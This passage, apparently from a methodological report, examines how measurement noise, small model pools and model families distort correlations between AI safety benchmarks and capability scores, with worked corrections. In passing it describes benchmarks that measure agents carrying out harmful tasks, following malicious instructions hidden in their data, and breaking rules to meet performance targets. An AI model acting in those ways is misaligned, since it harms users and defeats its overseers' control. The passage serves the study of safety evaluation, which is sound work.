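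Results from wider collections of benchmarks are mixed. Among recent frontier models, *One Capability or Many?* (2026) still found a first component that explained 79.4% of the variance. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), eight benchmarks had a mean correlation of 0.82, but the correlation between HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark, was just 0.04. Some models may lack a score on one of these two tests, so a single figure like this is weak evidence. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a second component, jokingly called "Claudiness", on which models score high if they are good at coding but poor at vision and mathematics.

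*Messier* (2026) gives the clearest sign that agentic skill is partly separate. It covers 55 models on five groups of agent benchmarks, from programming to operating graphical interfaces. The first component explained 54.8% of the variance, and it took three components to reach 80%. The benchmarks probably overlap more than this suggests, because the analysis filled gaps in the table with average values, which weakens correlations. Even so, a capability score built from exams and puzzles could miss a good deal of what makes one agent better than another. If a safety benchmark has models act as agents, its scores may depend on that missing skill, which would lower their correlation with the capability score for a reason unrelated to safety or noise.

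## How noise lowers a correlation, and how to correct for it

Noise in either of two scores lowers the correlation between them, and the two reliabilities determine by how much. Statisticians call this effect attenuation. To see where it comes from, write each observed score as a true score plus an error:

observed safety score = S + e

observed capability score = C + f

The derivation is simplest for Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks. Pearson's correlation is the covariance of the two scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. The covariance is the average, over all the models, of a model's deviation from the mean on one score times its deviation from the mean on the other.

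The covariance of the observed scores has four parts:

cov(S + e, C + f) = cov(S, C) + cov(S, f) + cov(e, C) + cov(e, f)

If the errors are unrelated to the true scores and to each other, the last three parts are zero, and noise leaves the covariance as it was. The standard deviations do grow, because the variance of the errors adds to the variance of the true scores. Reliability is the true-score variance divided by the observed variance, so each observed standard deviation equals the true one divided by the square root of the reliability. Noise therefore enlarges only the bottom of the fraction:

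observed correlation = true correlation × √(safety reliability × capability reliability)

The four invented models from the first section had observed safety scores of 56, 72, 68 and 84, with a reliability of 0.8. Their true scores rose linearly with capability, which ran from 1 to 4 and had no noise. The formula predicts a correlation of √(0.8 × 1), or 0.894, which is exactly the Pearson correlation between the observed safety scores and capability.

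Testing more models doesn't close the gap between the observed and the true correlation. Yule warned in his textbook *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics* that "no mere increase in the number of observations" can reduce it. With 2,600 models instead of 26, the observed correlation would vary less by chance, but it would still vary around the same wrong value.

The formula depends on four assumptions:

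- For every model, the errors average to zero over the replicates. Such errors cannot systematically follow any fixed property of the models, so the second and third parts of the covariance are zero. The definition of a true score guarantees this, but only by counting any lasting flaw in the test as part of the true score.
- The errors in the two scores are independent of each other. If they are not, they can raise or lower the observed correlation depending on their sign, as *Some Aspects of Measurement Error in Linear Regression of Astronomical Data* (2007) explains.
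- The reliabilities and the correlation come from the same model pool, and from scores that average the same number of replicates.
- The correlation is Pearson's. For rank correlations the formula is an approximation.

Li and Ni also require that no replicate shift all the units' scores at once. This requirement matters here only if the reliability estimate measures absolute agreement instead of consistency.

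The formula uses the average error variance across models, so the errors can differ in size between models. A model that gets half the questions right has a noisier score than one that gets 95% right. But these differences limit how far a reliability estimate applies to other models. Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error and its estimation*, study chemical measurements whose errors grow in proportion to the quantity measured. The amount of noise then depends on the average level of the readings, so a reliability estimated from one range of readings would be wrong for another.

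### Spearman's correction

Spearman's 1904 article in the *American Journal of Psychology*, "The Proof and Measurement of Association between Two Things", turns the formula round:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(safety reliability × capability reliability)

This correction is called disattenuation. Spearman's original version, which Yule reproduces, requires two measurements of each quantity. The numerator is the fourth root of the product of the four correlations between a measurement of one quantity and a measurement of the other. The denominator is the square root of the product of the two correlations between repeated measurements of the same quantity. These two correlations estimate reliability, so both versions make the same correction. An evaluator who has run a safety benchmark and the capability benchmarks twice on every model can use the original version directly.

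Suppose that two safety benchmarks, A and B, both have a correlation of 0.60 with a capability score whose reliability is 0.90. Benchmark A has a reliability of 0.50 and benchmark B one of 0.95. The corrected correlations are

- A: 0.60 / √(0.50 × 0.90) = 0.89
- B: 0.60 / √(0.95 × 0.90) = 0.65

The true scores on A follow capability closely, while those on B follow it only moderately. The observed correlations gave no hint of this.

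### Capability, distinct variance and noise

The same numbers divide the variance of a safety score into three parts. With r for the observed correlation, they are

capability = r² / capability reliability

noise = 1 − safety reliability

distinct = safety reliability − r² / capability reliability

The first line follows from the correction. The squared true correlation is the share of the true scores' variance that capability accounts for, and multiplying it by the safety reliability turns it into a share of the observed variance. The safety reliability then cancels out, which is why the capability part is the same for both benchmarks:

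| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety reliability | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Corrected correlation | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Capability | 40% | 40% |
| Distinct | 10% | 55% |
| Noise | 50% | 5% |
| "Distinct" if noise is ignored | 64% | 64% |

The last row shows the result of squaring 0.60 and attributing the remaining 64% of the variance to something other than capability. For B this is fairly close, since 55 of the 64 points are real distinct variance, 5 are noise in the safety score, and 4 come from noise in the capability score. For A it overstates the distinct variance by a factor of more than six.

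A case in biology closely resembles benchmark A. Cells copy genes into messenger RNA (mRNA) and use the copies to build proteins. Measurements of yeast suggested that mRNA levels explained roughly 40% of the variation in protein levels, and many biologists took this as evidence that the rest came mostly from regulation at later stages. Csárdi, Franks and colleagues (2015), in *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes*, compared 38 sets of mRNA measurements and 20 sets of protein measurements. The typical correlation between two studies was only 0.62 for mRNA and 0.57 for protein. With that much noise, even a perfect correlation between mRNA and protein would have appeared as about 0.60. The median observed correlation was 0.54. After allowing for noise and missing data, Csárdi and colleagues estimated the true correlation at 0.93,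 which means mRNA explains more than 85% of the variation.

They also had evidence that did not depend on Spearman's formula. For 549 genes with at least eight measurements each of mRNA and protein, they averaged increasing numbers of measurements. The share of protein variation that mRNA explained rose from 33% to 72%, as one would expect if noise had been lowering the correlation.

The size of the correction depended on what counted as a replicate. Repeated measurements within a study had median correlations of 0.97 for mRNA and 0.93 for protein. Correcting with those values would have raised the correlation of 0.54 only to 0.57. Csárdi and colleagues instead used the agreement between studies, which treats every difference between laboratories as noise, although they acknowledge that some of those differences may reflect real variation in how the yeast grew. A benchmark maker must likewise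 choose whether to estimate noise by rerunning one judge or by bringing in other judges.

Correcting for noise has already changed a conclusion in research on language models. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) compared correlations between psychological scales in human data with those produced by language models. The models' correlations looked exaggerated. When the researchers corrected the human correlations for noise, the slope relating the two sets fell to around 1.0, so the models' correlations had probably looked exaggerated because noise had lowered the human ones. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) also corrected only the human correlations, and found a weakness in this method. With 16 short subscales instead of seven full scales, the corrected slope depended on the reliability cutoff for including a subscale.

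### The published correlations under assumed reliabilities

Nobody appears to have applied the correction to Ren and colleagues' main capabilities correlations, and the reliabilities of the safety scores in their pool are unknown. The table therefore illustrates the correction using the capability score's reliability of 0.96, estimated in the previous section, and two assumed reliabilities for each safety score.

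| Safety benchmark | Published correlation | Corrected, reliability 0.95 | Corrected, reliability 0.80 | Capability part | Distinct part, reliability 0.95 | Distinct part, reliability 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 69% | 26% | 11% |
| MT-Bench | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 65% | 30% | 15% |
| Sycophancy | −0.67 | −0.70 | −0.76 | 46% | 49% | 34% |
| Discrim-Eval | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 11% | 84% | 69% |
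| CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 8% | 87% | 72% |

If TruthfulQA's reliability were 0.69, equal to the share of its score variance that tracks capability, its true scores would follow capability perfectly. That seems too low for a test of 817 questions in a pool of such unequal models. The earlier estimate, which counted only noise from the questions, was about 0.97, and other noise would lower this somewhat. At 0.95, about a quarter of the variance in TruthfulQA scores is distinct from capability. Ren and colleagues took the correlation as a sign that the benchmark mostly measures capability, but it could leave a fair amount of room for something else, and more if the safety score were more precise.

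This result is sensitive to the reliability of the capability score. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found a reliability of only 0.789 for scores of general ability on the second version of the Hugging Face leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. That leaderboard uses different benchmarks and models, so 0.789 does not replace 0.96. But if the capability score in the table were that unreliable, the distinct part of TruthfulQA would shrink from 26% to 11%, even with a safety reliability of 0.95.

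For MT-Bench, a reliability of 0.80 has some support because it matches the ceiling that Anand estimated for a single judge. Correcting for it would raise the correlation from 0.79 to 0.90, though the right correction is probably smaller for a pool as varied as this one.

The low correlations for the two bias tests are harder to attribute to noise. Discrim-Eval's 0.33 is consistent with a true correlation of 0.8 only if the test's reliability is below about 0.18, and the CrowS-Pairs figure of 0.285 only if its reliability is below about 0.13. In either case, more than four-fifths of the variance in scores between models would be noise. A test could be that unreliable, particularly if the models' true scores lie close together, but the claim would need evidence. If their reliability is even moderate, both tests measure something other than the general capability of these models. That may not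 be bias, since a steady preference for the first answer option would also count as distinct variance.

The correction also strengthens negative correlations. If the sycophancy score has a reliability of 0.80, its true correlation with capability is −0.76 rather than the published −0.67, so the score is even less independent of capability than it appeared.

Each of these estimates is based on 26 models or fewer, so a corrected value near or above 1 may be due to chance. Moss (2019), in *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error*, warns against concluding from such a value that two tests measure the same thing.

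### Rank correlations

The correction is not exact for Spearman rank correlations, which are what the published figures report. In the four-model example, the observed rank correlation was 0.80 and the true one was 1. Dividing 0.80 by √0.8 gives 0.89, so the correction recovers about half of the loss.

Four models are an extreme case. In a large pool where both scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), an exact relation connects the two kinds of correlation:

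Spearman correlation = (6/π) × arcsin(Pearson correlation / 2)

This lets us check the shortcut on benchmark A. Its rank correlation of 0.60 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 0.62. Correcting that gives 0.92, which converts back to a true rank correlation of 0.91. The shortcut, which applies the formula directly to the rank correlation, gives 0.89. The error of 0.02 is small compared with the uncertainty about the reliabilities.

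With other distributions, the formula can correct too much. An extreme error can distort a Pearson correlation badly, but it can move a model only as far as the top or bottom of a ranking. Spearman recommended ranks partly for this reason. *Biases in standard measures of intergenerational income dependence* (Nybom and Stuhler, 2015) found considerably less attenuation in rank-based measures than in the others it studied, using Swedish data on the incomes of parents and children. If a few models' scores are far off, for example because of a broken answer format, dividing the rank correlation by the usual factor may push it above its true value.

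Kitagawa, Nybom and Stuhler (2018), in *Measurement Error and Rank Correlations*, developed a correction for rank correlations. Small errors can reverse the order of two models only if their true scores are close. The method therefore estimates how the differences between pairs of scores are distributed near zero, uses this to approximate the bias, and subtracts the result from the observed correlation. In simulations it removed between 50% and 80% of the bias, depending on the sample size and the amount of noise. It improved accuracy in samples as small as 100, which is about four times the number of chat models that Ren and colleagues tested. For a pool as small as theirs, reporting a corrected Pearson correlation next to the rank correlation and checking whether the two agree is probably more useful.

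### Why fixed cut-offs are unfair

Ren and colleagues' 40% cut-off is much stricter for precise benchmarks than for noisy ones. For a safety benchmark with a reliability of 0.95, an observed correlation of 0.40 corresponds to a true correlation of 0.42. With a reliability of 0.50 it corresponds to 0.58, and with 0.20 to 0.91. A benchmark with a reliability below 0.17 would be expected to fall under the cut-off even if its true scores followed capability perfectly. If the cut-off applied to true correlations, the two bias tests that pass in the published results would fail at quite ordinary levels of noise, Discrim-Eval with a reliability below 0.72 and CrowS-Pairs with a reliability below 0.53.

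Saccenti and colleagues describe a similar cut-off in networks of molecules, where researchers link two substances if their concentrations have a correlation of at least 0.6. In their simulation, an error variance of about 15% of the biological variance was enough to push real links below the cut-off. This much error leaves a reliability of 0.87, which would count as good for a benchmark.

A cut-off on observed correlations also favors shorter tests. Suppose that TruthfulQA has a reliability of 0.97 with its 817 questions. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a random selection of 20 questions would have a reliability of 0.44, and the capabilities correlation would drop from 0.81 to about 0.55. With seven questions, the correlation would be about 0.38, and TruthfulQA would join the benchmarks with low correlations even though its questions were of the same kind. Researchers are unlikely to shorten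 a benchmark deliberately to achieve this, but those who follow the advice to aim for a low correlation could end up preferring small, noisy tests without noticing.

Ren and colleagues' comparison with the SAT and the ACT has the same weakness. If both tests have a reliability of 0.90 (an assumption for illustration), the observed correlation of 0.815 means a true correlation of 0.91. A safety benchmark that overlapped with capability just as much, but had a reliability of 0.50, would have an observed correlation of only 0.63 and would look clearly more distinct from capability than the SAT is from the ACT.

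Their other reference point, the mean correlation of 0.675 between capability benchmarks, is biased in the opposite direction. It compares single benchmarks with each other, while a capabilities correlation compares one benchmark with a score built from 12. Combining 12 benchmarks removes much of what is peculiar to each, including its noise. A thirteenth benchmark that correlated at 0.675 with each of the 12 would correlate at about 0.81 with their average. Ren and colleagues regard GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and QuALITY (questions about long texts) as capability benchmarks, and in the same study these had correlations of 0.78 and 0.89 with the capability score, which is consistent with this estimate. A safety benchmark at 0.70 may therefore be somewhat more distinct from capability than the comparison with 0.675 implies.

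A fairer comparison would correct each correlation for the reliability of the two measures involved, or use capability benchmarks about as reliable as the safety benchmark and correlate them with the same capability score.

### Arguments over whether to correct

One objection is that a corrected correlation describes a test without measurement error, which nobody can run. A company choosing between two models sees one noisy score for each, and no calculation can recover the true scores. Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* relays similar warnings from the psychologist Paul Muchinsky that correcting a correlation does not make the test better at predicting anything, is no substitute for precise measurement, and produces a figure that is not directly comparable with uncorrected correlations. A table that mixes the two kinds would therefore mislead readers.

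The correction may also create a bad incentive, because a lower reliability estimate produces a higher corrected correlation. In research on hiring, critics have complained that psychologists accept poor reliabilities for job performance ratings and then report impressive corrected correlations between selection tests and performance. Someone who wants to dismiss a safety benchmark as a capability test could likewise choose a pessimistic estimate of its reliability. Publishing the observed correlation, both reliabilities and how they were obtained would at least let readers see this.

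The main reply is that a claim about what a benchmark measures is a claim about the trait behind the scores. When Ren and colleagues write that a low correlation indicates attributes distinct from general capabilities, they mean a lasting difference between models, and noise is not evidence of one. Muchinsky's last point supports correction for this purpose, because correction helps distinguish a correlation that is low due to measurement error from one that is low because the two things are unrelated. For this kind of claim, the case for correcting seems clearly stronger than the case against.

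An evaluator can also get closer to the ideal test than the objection suggests, by averaging scores. If the noise in benchmarks A and B comes from differences between runs, the correction predicts that averaging four runs for each score will raise A's correlation with capability from 0.60 to 0.76, but B's only to 0.61. If A's correlation stays at 0.60, either the reliability estimate or the assumptions are wrong. The yeast researchers' averages were a check of this kind.

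Correcting for noise does not remove lasting flaws in a test, so even a corrected correlation of 1 between an honesty test and capability would not show that honesty and capability are the same thing.

For people who use the scores to make decisions, it makes sense to correct only for noise in the capability score. Similarly, psychologists who study hiring often correct for noise in the performance ratings but not in the selection test, because an employer has to rely on the test result as it is. For both A and B, this one-sided correction gives 0.60 / √0.90, or 0.63. Squaring that gives the share of observed variance that capability accounts for, which is 40%.

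A buyer who wants the safest of several equally capable models needs to look at the remaining 60%. On benchmark B, about nine-tenths of that 60% reflects lasting differences between the models, but on benchmark A, five-sixths of it is noise, so the model with the best score may well rank first by luck.

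## Why the correction can fail with few or similar models

Even perfectly measured scores give an imprecise correlation when there are only 26 models, because another 26 models would give a different value. Fisher's transformation is the usual way to estimate this sampling error. It converts a correlation r into

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

With n models, the standard error of z is about 1/√(n − 3). The 95% interval is z ± 1.96 standard errors, converted back to a correlation. With 26 models, the interval for an observed correlation of 0.80 runs from 0.60 to 0.91, and for 0.30 it runs from −0.10 to 0.62. Rank correlations vary somewhat more, so their intervals are a little wider.

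Having few models leaves low correlations more uncertain than high ones. TruthfulQA's published correlation has an interval from 0.62 to 0.91, well above Ren and colleagues' cut-off of 0.40. The intervals for the bias tests run from −0.06 to 0.64 (Discrim-Eval) and from −0.12 to 0.61 (CrowS-Pairs). Among models in general, rather than just these 26, either test's link to capability could be absent or fairly strong. An observed correlation among 26 models would have to be about 0.01 or lower for its whole interval to lie below 0.40.

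### Intervals for corrected correlations

The simplest way to correct an interval is to divide both ends by the same number as the correlation itself. Benchmarks A and B from the earlier example both had an observed correlation of 0.60, which has an interval from 0.28 to 0.80 with 26 models. The correction gives

- A (reliability 0.50): 0.89, with an interval from 0.41 to 1.19
- B (reliability 0.95): 0.65, with an interval from 0.30 to 0.87

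No true correlation can exceed 1, so A's interval ends at 1. The intervals overlap for most of their length, even though the corrected values look very different. Low correlations are even less informative. With a safety reliability of 0.50 and a capability reliability of 0.96, an observed correlation of 0.30 has a corrected interval from −0.14 to 0.89.

These intervals are still too narrow because they treat the reliabilities as known, when they are estimates from the same few models. The Hunter–Schmidt interval, a standard method in psychology, has the same weakness. In Moss's simulations with samples of 50 to 400 people, its 95% intervals contained the true correlation only 82% of the time on average, and they did worst in samples below 200.

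Moss's alternative takes every combination of an observed-score correlation and two reliabilities that is compatible with the data, and includes the corrected correlation each one produces. The resulting intervals contained the true correlation about 99% of the time, so they are wider than necessary. In one example, two questionnaires about self-image had a correlation of 0.57 among 488 children and reliabilities of 0.56 and 0.55, which gives a corrected correlation of 1.03. Moss's interval runs from 0.84 to 1, compared with 0.92 to 1 for Hunter–Schmidt. In another example, with a correlation of 0.20, reliabilities of 0.45 and 0.55, and a sample of 100, his interval runs from −0.16 to almost 1. That sample is about four times as large as the number of models in the safety studies.

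### Dividing by a reliability close to zero

Errors in an estimated reliability distort the corrected correlation most when the reliability is low. If the true value is 0.20 and the estimate is 0.05, the corrected correlation is twice as large as it should be. The intraclass correlation can also give a negative estimate, in which case there may be no real square root to divide by.

Li and Ni found failures of this kind in CIFAR-100, a collection of 50,000 training images in 100 classes. They measured how hard each image is for a neural network to learn in two ways, by the size of the network's error early in training and by how much its confidence in the right answer fluctuates. Within each class of about 500 images, they averaged each measure over two training runs, correlated the averages, and estimated the reliabilities from the same runs. Spearman's correction produced correlations above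 1 in magnitude in 70 of the 100 classes, with the largest at about 24,000.

Reliabilities near zero explain the most extreme values but probably not all 70. In 97 classes, both reliabilities were distinguishable from zero, at least by a lenient test. The two measures also came from the same training runs, and their errors had a correlation of 0.28. In a simulation, an error correlation of 0.3 raised the corrected value by 0.15. That would push many classes past 1 if the true correlation is around 0.9, as Li and Ni's later analysis of all 50,000 images suggests.

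Li and Ni prove that using separate runs for the correlation and for the reliabilities does not fix the problem with the division. The mean squared error of the corrected correlation is still infinite, even counting only cases where both estimated reliabilities are positive.

The square of the corrected correlation has both estimated reliabilities in its denominator. Suppose the probability that one of these estimates falls in a small interval just above zero is roughly proportional to the interval's width. Estimates between 0.01 and 0.1 are then ten times as likely as estimates between 0.001 and 0.01, but the smaller estimates produce squares ten times as large, so both ranges add the same amount to the average. The range from 0.0001 to 0.001 adds that amount again, as does each smaller range, so the average is infinite. Separate runs make the numerator independent of the denominator, but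 the denominator can still come arbitrarily close to zero.

A typical estimate can be good even when the average error is infinite. For any fixed reliability, the chance of estimating it as near zero falls exponentially as the number of units grows. In Li and Ni's simulations with 50 units and a reliability of 0.8, the plain correction did as well as versions with safeguards. The correction is less dependable with small samples and noisy scores, and many model pools have both.

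### When to leave a correlation uncorrected

Li and Ni propose a rule that corrects only when the data support it. With K replicates for each of N units, it works as follows:

1. For each score, compute MSB/MSW, the ratio of the variation between units to the variation within them. Compare it with the value that it would exceed in only 10% of cases if the reliability were zero.
2. If either score fails this test, report the observed correlation and label the correction as declined.
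3. If both pass, replace each estimated reliability with an upper confidence bound, 1 − (1 − estimate)/q, where q comes from the F distribution, the standard distribution for ratios of variances.
4. Divide by the square root of the product of the two bounds, and cut off any result outside the range from −1 to 1.

The upper bounds make the correction smaller than the plain correction, and the test limits how large it can be. The table gives mean squared errors from their simulations, with three replicates and a true correlation of 0.4 unless stated otherwise. The reliabilities are for the three-replicate averages.

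| Units | Reliabilities | Error, uncorrected | Error, with the rule | Correction declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 94% |
| 50 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 87% |
| 50, true correlation 0.8 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 86% |
| 50 | 0.3 and 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 42% |
| 500 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 12% |

The rule more than halves the error with 500 units but mostly returns the uncorrected value with 20 or 50. An interval would convey the uncertainty better, but at a reliability of 0.2 the one Li and Ni tried had an average width of about 1.9, nearly as wide as the full range from −1 to 1.

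Their units are training images, which number in the hundreds or thousands. With 26 models and two runs each, passing the test at the stricter 5% level requires a ratio above about 1.94, so the estimated reliability of the two-run average must exceed 1 − 1/1.94, or 0.48. At the 10% level, the threshold is about 0.40. At the 5% level, the correction can multiply the observed correlation by at most 1.36.

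If the reliabilities of A and B describe averages of two runs, both benchmarks pass the 5% test, A narrowly and B easily. The rule then uses 0.74 instead of 0.50 for A's reliability and 0.95 instead of 0.90 for the capability score's. A's corrected correlation is 0.71, compared with 0.89 from the plain formula, and B's is 0.62, compared with 0.65. A is a borderline case, though, because a benchmark with a true reliability of 0.50 would pass the test only about half the time.

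This caution favors one side of the dispute over safety benchmarks, because leaving a low correlation uncorrected makes the benchmark look distinct from capability, the same error that noise causes. "Declined" should therefore be read as meaning that the data cannot settle how distinct the benchmark is, not as support for the low value. Adding replicate runs is a better response, since more runs are usually easier to get than more models. If the average of two runs has a reliability of 0.50, the average of ten has a reliability of 0.83, and a score that reliable would almost always pass.

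### How the model pool changes the result

As the four-model example in the first section showed, reliability can fall even on a long test when the models' true scores are close together. Suppose that a safety test has 400 items and that models pass 67% of them on average, so that the choice of items gives a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. Reliability is 0.975 if the observed scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, but only 0.65 if the standard deviation is 4 points.

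Li and Ni's results for language models show how strongly a test's reliability depends on which models are compared. On the science questions of ARC-Easy, 15 models with between 135 million and 7 billion parameters had accuracies from 25% to 96%, with a standard deviation of 24 points. The top four scored between 92% and 97%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. If these accuracies are treated as true scores, a 400-question version of the test would have a reliability of 0.99 for all 15 models but about 0.61 for the top four. Similarly, *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) found that a small selection of questions agrees better with the full benchmark when models differ more in performance. *STRABLE* (2026) derives a related result. As two benchmarks of equal size grow, how quickly their rankings come to agree depends on the pair of models that is hardest to tell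 apart.

A narrow pool of models also changes the true correlation, an effect called range restriction. In an invented example, the true safety score rises by 5 points for each unit of capability and also varies for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 9 points. Noise in the measured safety score has a standard deviation of 5 points, and the capability score has no noise.

| | Wide pool | Narrow pool |
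|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of capability | 3 | 0.75 |
| True correlation | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| Reliability of the safety score | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Observed correlation | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Distinct part of the variance | 24% | 67% |

The test looks like a capability test in the wide pool, but its correlation with capability falls below the 40% cut-off in the narrow one. Disattenuation raises the narrow pool's correlation only from 0.34 to 0.38, because 0.38 is the true correlation among those models. Both pools' figures are correct, but the wide pool's is useful for predicting whether larger models will score better, while the narrow pool's is useful for choosing between models of similar strength. Ren and colleagues used a varied pool, so their high correlations do not show that the benchmarks are useless for comparing today's leading models.

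A very wide pool of models can also make a test look more precise than it is. Suppose 13 small models all have a true score of 40 and 13 large ones all have 80, with noise of 5 points. Reliability across the pool is 0.94, but the ranking within each group is random. The correlation with capability comes entirely from the difference between small and large models, and anything else that differs between the two groups could explain it. Plotting the scores and computing the correlation within each group would reveal the problem.

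### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when most models score close to the maximum, as they do on some datasets in HELM Safety, a suite of safety tests from Stanford University. Noise from the choice of items shrinks near the maximum, but the differences between models often shrink faster. With 400 items and an average score of 97.5%, the standard error is only 0.8 points, but if the observed scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, reliability is 0.39.

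*Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) describes pairs of leading models in which both answered at least 171 of 180 questions correctly and their scores differed by one answer. One answer is 0.56 percentage points, about a third of the standard error of a single model's score at that level.

Wang and colleagues first used a jailbreak test with one role-play prompt, and 11 of 22 models got the maximum score by refusing every request. When they averaged over three jailbreak prompts, no model scored the maximum, and the test's capability-adjusted correlation with AgentHarm, which scores whether agents carry out harmful tasks, rose from 0.50 to 0.72. Harder items can reveal differences among models that refuse every request on an easier test. Disattenuation could not have reliably produced the same increase, because it had no observed differences among those models to correct.

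### Models from the same family

The intervals above assume that each model is an independent observation. Many are not, because developers release several sizes and versions of one model, and other people fine-tune them. Related models share training data, methods and sometimes weights, so they tend to have similar scores. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examined 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture. They fell into six groups, each with one model trained from scratch and its fine-tuned descendants.

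Models from the same family also make similar mistakes. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of 17 models that process images and text, the average correlation between two models' answers was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. By the study's measure, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) found median correlations between 0.68 and 0.78 within families, using a measure matched on the models' scores. These figures describe answers to individual questions, so they do not give the effective number of models in a capabilities correlation. That number depends on how similar the total safety and capability scores are among models from the same family.

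An example with 24 models in six families of four shows the range of possibilities. If an observed correlation is 0.80 and the models are independent, the interval runs from 0.59 to 0.91. If the members of each family are identical, there are really only six observations, and the interval runs from −0.03 to 0.98. For cases in between, the effective number of models is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1) × f₁ × f₂)

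where m is the size of each family, and f₁ and f₂ are the shares of the variance in the two scores that lie between families. If both shares are 0.7, the 24 models count as about ten, and the interval runs from about 0.33 to 0.95.

A bootstrap over families estimates this uncertainty. The researcher draws whole families at random, with replacement, until the sample has as many families as the original pool, and repeats this many times. The correlation, the reliabilities and the correction are recomputed for each sample, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If it is unclear which models belong to the same family, tests on their weights can help define the groups, as can *PhyloLM* (2024), which reconstructs family trees from models' outputs using methods from population genetics.

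The adjusted correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test was based on 19 models from eight developers. When Wang and colleagues resampled the developers, the interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97. Grouping by developer matters especially for safety scores. In a larger pool, after adjusting for capability, they estimated that developers accounted for 34% of the variation in one safety measure and 57% in another. Removing a single developer could also change a result considerably. The correlation between InjecAgent, a test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in an agent's data, and R-Judge, a test of recognising unsafe behaviour, was 0.30, but it ranged from 0.03 to 0.48 depending on which developer they left out.

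With only eight developers, even this bootstrap is rough, since it cannot represent kinds of developers missing from the pool. It also reuses the same observed scores in every draw, so the researcher has to resample items and runs within each draw to include their noise.

### Do agent-safety benchmarks really disagree?

Noise and small pools of models could also explain the often-quoted findings that safety benchmarks rank models in unrelated orders. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, compared 12 models on four benchmarks. They ran AgentHarm, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which also tests resistance to hidden instructions. They used published scores for ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules to meet performance targets.

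They measured agreement with Kendall's W. Add up each model's ranks on the m benchmarks, and let S be the sum of the squared distances of these totals from their mean. With n models and no ties,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Kendall's W is 1 if all the benchmarks rank the models in the same order. If the rankings are unrelated, it averages 1/m for m benchmarks, or 0.25 for four. Li and colleagues found a W of 0.10 (p = 0.94) and concluded that the rankings were no more concordant than random ones. Recomputing W from their rounded table gives 0.15, or 0.19 with the usual correction for ties, and both are still below 0.25. W covers only 11 models because one had no AgentHarm result. With so few models, W would have to exceed about 0.46 to be significant at the 5% level.

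Their table also makes it possible to estimate how much of each ranking is noise. The reliabilities below count only noise from the limited number of test cases, assuming the cases are independent. The last column leaves out Grok 4.20, whose scores were far from the others'.

| Benchmark | Cases per model | Reliability, 11 models | Reliability without Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 250 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
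| ODCV-Bench | 78–80 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| AgentHarm | 50 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| InjecAgent | 50 | 0.02 | none, all scores are 0 |

On InjecAgent, no attack succeeded against ten of the 11 models, and one of 50 succeeded against Grok 4.20, so that ranking contains almost no information. AgentHarm separates Grok 4.20 from the rest, but the order of the other ten is largely due to chance, as several of them differ by a single case. Noise and saturation therefore probably account for much of the lack of agreement in these two rankings.

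Measurement error is very unlikely to explain the disagreement between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench. If the true scores on the two benchmarks agreed perfectly, their reliabilities would imply an observed correlation of about 0.92, but the actual rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was −0.53. The negative correlation itself is less certain, because it was no longer significant after Li and colleagues corrected for testing six pairs.

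A reversed scale is another possible explanation. Li and colleagues computed AgentDojo's attack rate as one minus its security score. By that measure, attacks always succeeded against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Grok 4.20, the least safe of the 11 models on the other three benchmarks, was the safest. They interpret this as real vulnerability in capable models that follow every instruction, and point out that four of AgentDojo's five simulated workplaces ranked the models similarly, but a reversed scale would produce the same consistency. Reversing the AgentDojo scores raises W from 0.19 to 0.56 (p-value about 0.01). Nothing in the published table proves that the scale was reversed, but the conclusion depends on the AgentDojo column, so it would be worth checking those scores against the raw logs.

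Wang and colleagues provide better evidence that agent-safety benchmarks disagree. They compared 18 models and estimated each benchmark's reliability by splitting its test cases in half. The reliabilities were at least 0.96 for R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, so correcting a typical correlation of 0.22 for noise raises it only to about 0.23. They ran each model once, so these reliabilities don't account for anything that would shift a whole run, such as a provider changing the model behind the same name. Sampling error is the larger problem. An apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm among the first seven models disappeared when they had tested 18, and even if all 18 models were independent, a correlation of 0.22 would have a confidence interval from −0.27 to 0.62.

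## Adjusting for a capability score that is itself noisy

A safety benchmark can correlate closely with capability and still measure something else as well. To check for this, researchers test whether the safety score predicts an outcome they care about, such as how often an agent does harm, among models of equal capability. If it does, the benchmark has incremental validity, meaning that it improves on predictions made from the capability score alone. But the capability score is noisy too, and because of that noise, a benchmark that measures only capability can pass the test.

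### Partial correlation

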